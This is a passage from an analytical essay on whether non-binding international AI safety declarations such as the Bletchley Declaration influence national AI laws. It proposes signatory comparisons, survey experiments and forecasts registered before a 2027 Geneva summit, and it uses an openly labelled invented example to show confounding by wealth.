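At face value, signing raised the share of countries with binding rules by 10 points, which is three extra countries. Defenders would call this a stepping stone. But suppose we divide the same 60 countries by wealth and the size of their AI industry:

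| Invented example | Rich, with a large AI industry | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | From 3 to 9 of 20 (+30 points) | 0 of 10 throughout |
| Non-signatories | From 0 to 3 of 10 (+30 points) | 0 of 20 throughout |

Signing makes no difference once countries are compared with others of similar wealth and AI industry size. Rich countries with a large AI industry added rules at the same rate whether or not they signed, and the 10-point gap arose only because the signatories included twice as many of these countries as the non-signatories did. This is plausible, because a rich government can afford specialist staff and a country with many AI companies has more to regulate. Wealth and a large AI industry also make a country more likely to attend a summit.

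The subtraction would have removed a constant head start, but not the effect of wealth if rich countries also legislate faster once AI becomes a political issue.

Wealth could also bias the comparison the other way. Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, found that richer American states produce more legislative activity, but their AI bills fail more often. A large AI industry likewise gives a government more to regulate and more companies lobbying against regulation.

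Even if wealth made no difference, 60 countries would be too few. In the first table, six of the 30 signatories and three of the 30 non-signatories gained rules, so the standard error of the 10-point difference is √(0.2 × 0.8/30 + 0.1 × 0.9/30), or about 9 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly −8 to +28 points, so the data would be compatible with the declaration having any effect from preventing about two laws to producing about eight.

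Researchers would need nearly 200 countries in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true effect of 10 points, but the UN has only 193 members in total.

Real data would be less conclusive than the invented example. Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, and New Zealand joined a year later. Few of these 30 parties have passed binding rules for frontier developers. Finland did not sign but is subject to the EU's AI Act, so researchers would have to decide whether to count that act once or once for each of the 27 member states. Governments that did not sign could still read the declaration and act on it, which makes them an imperfect comparison group. The General Assembly resolutions have no comparison group, because the whole membership adopted them.

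Governments also chose whether to sign, and their plans for a law may have affected that choice. Researchers can adjust for national income, but no database records governments' intentions, so this study depends on the interviews.

Good records of which rules exist would still help. When Schwab and colleagues mapped 20 jurisdictions, they recorded a "confirmed absence" of rules only after a predefined search, so a gap in their data means they looked and found nothing. They also deposit dated versions of the dataset, which would let others measure change from July 2026 onwards.

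Researchers using such data should count the duties that bills impose rather than the bills themselves. *Regulate, Promote, or Study?* (Langehennig and Roney, 2026) found that a quarter of American state AI bills were purely procedural, creating task forces, studies or reports. If researchers counted a task force as progress, a government that set one up in response to a summit would wrongly count as evidence for the defenders' view.

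### Showing people a declaration

Experiments avoid the problem of self-selection, because researchers decide at random who reads what. The existing experiments on voluntary pledges mostly concern the environment and conflict with each other, so someone needs to run one on AI declarations. It could have four groups:

- The first reads nothing about summits.
- The second reads a headline saying that 28 countries have agreed on AI safety.
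- The third reads the main passages of the Bletchley Declaration.
- The fourth reads the same passages and learns that they bind nobody.

If support for a law fell only in the second group, people would be overestimating declarations they know from the news. If support rose in the third group, the warning about catastrophic harm would be outweighing any reassurance.

Large surveys on AI policy are feasible. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of hypothetical AI policies. Respondents chose policies that put safety ahead of innovation more often than the reverse, by 12 percentage points. Their preferences for government over company control, and for international over national rules, were about a quarter as strong. Researchers could repeat the survey and show some respondents a declaration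 first.

Support for regulation was so high that even the less popular options scored above the midpoint of the scale. Support also seems steady. In a repeated University of Maryland poll, 72 per cent of Americans in 2024 wanted companies to tell the government, on request, how they had trained AI systems that make decisions, and 74 per cent did later. Answers to a simple question about whether governments should regulate AI might therefore stay the same even if people came to see regulation as less urgent. It would be better to ask whether a law should pass this year, or whether it matters more than a bill on housing.

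With 1,000 people in each of two groups, and answers on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 30, the margin of error on the difference between the groups' averages would be about 2.6 points. Legislators are harder to recruit. With 50 in each group, the margin would be about 12 points, so only a large effect would be detectable.

Researchers cannot assume that legislators respond as the public does. Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents with high incomes, a good education and professional or managerial jobs preferred government control more strongly than others did, but put less weight on safety. Malhotra and colleagues surveyed both officials and voters for their experiments on company pledges. A study of AI declarations should do the same, but include more national politicians than they did.

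### Forecasts registered before Geneva

The next summit is in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a notice from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. Blick's *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027* ("Geneva will host the world's biggest AI summit in 2027") reports that Switzerland will not hold a meeting of heads of state and government, to save money. It hopes for partnerships, specific projects and shared roadmaps. Another weak text should not change anyone's view of the dispute, because it would be compatible with all three positions.

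People on each side could instead publish probabilities before the summit for questions like these:

- Will both the United States and China endorse the Geneva text?
- Will a minister in a signatory country cite it in parliament by June 2028 as a reason not to legislate?
- Will the British government introduce a bill that imposes duties on frontier developers by June 2028?
- Will any country that endorses the text pass a law by June 2030 that cites it?

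The outcome in one country would settle little. If critics give a signatory a 10 per cent chance of passing a law and defenders give it 40 per cent, the absence of a law favours the critics by only 1.5 to 1. The same result in ten such countries would favour them by about 58 to 1, but only if the outcomes were independent, which they aren't, because one American election or serious AI accident could affect all ten.

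An accurate forecast also doesn't prove that the forecaster is right about causes. A critic might correctly predict that Britain will not legislate, even though the real reason is investment. Forecasters should therefore give two probabilities for each law, one if the government endorses the Geneva text and one if it doesn't. Only one can be tested, but the gap between them shows how much the forecaster thinks a declaration matters. A critic who answered 19 and 20 per cent would barely disagree with the third view.

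Governments could make this evidence easier to gather. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies report on their pledges, for example after six months, and state whether the pledges changed what they did. Signatories could do the same after Geneva. Their reports would be more credible if the signatories had published their plans for AI legislation beforehand.

### What researchers can learn by the end of 2027

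| Study | By the end of 2027 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet papers and interviews | Ministers' public statements; interviews with former ministers and officials | Private advice to ministers, in Britain from about 2043 |
| Text reuse | Results for existing bills and laws | Results for laws that governments have yet to write |
| Signatory comparison | A first estimate with very wide margins | More laws, but hardly any more countries |
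| Survey experiments | Effects on the public and a few legislators | Whether those effects last |
| Registered forecasts | What the Geneva text contains and who endorses it | Whether laws follow |

The interviews and the experiments would be the best studies to start with. The interviews can focus on the few bills that a declaration might have delayed, and the experiments are the only studies of the five that randomly assign who sees a declaration.

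### What should change each side's mind

Critics should become less confident if British and Australian officials, interviewed separately, agree that nobody brought up the summits when the bills stalled. Their confidence should fall further if legislators who read a declaration want a law at least as urgently as those who don't.

A dated memo advising a minister to drop a bill because of a declaration should substantially change defenders' view of what happened in that country, though it would not show that the same thing had happened elsewhere. Defenders should also lose confidence if drafters say they never consulted the declarations and the wording in their bills comes from older texts. Critics should reconsider their view if a clause imposes a duty in words first used at a summit and its drafter confirms that the words came from there.

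Supporters of the third view should change their minds if records or interviews show that the United States or China was willing in 2023 to negotiate binding limits on frontier developers but settled for a declaration. If either country joined a treaty with such limits in the 2030s, that would show only that its position had changed. A delayed national law would not refute the view, which is mostly about treaties.
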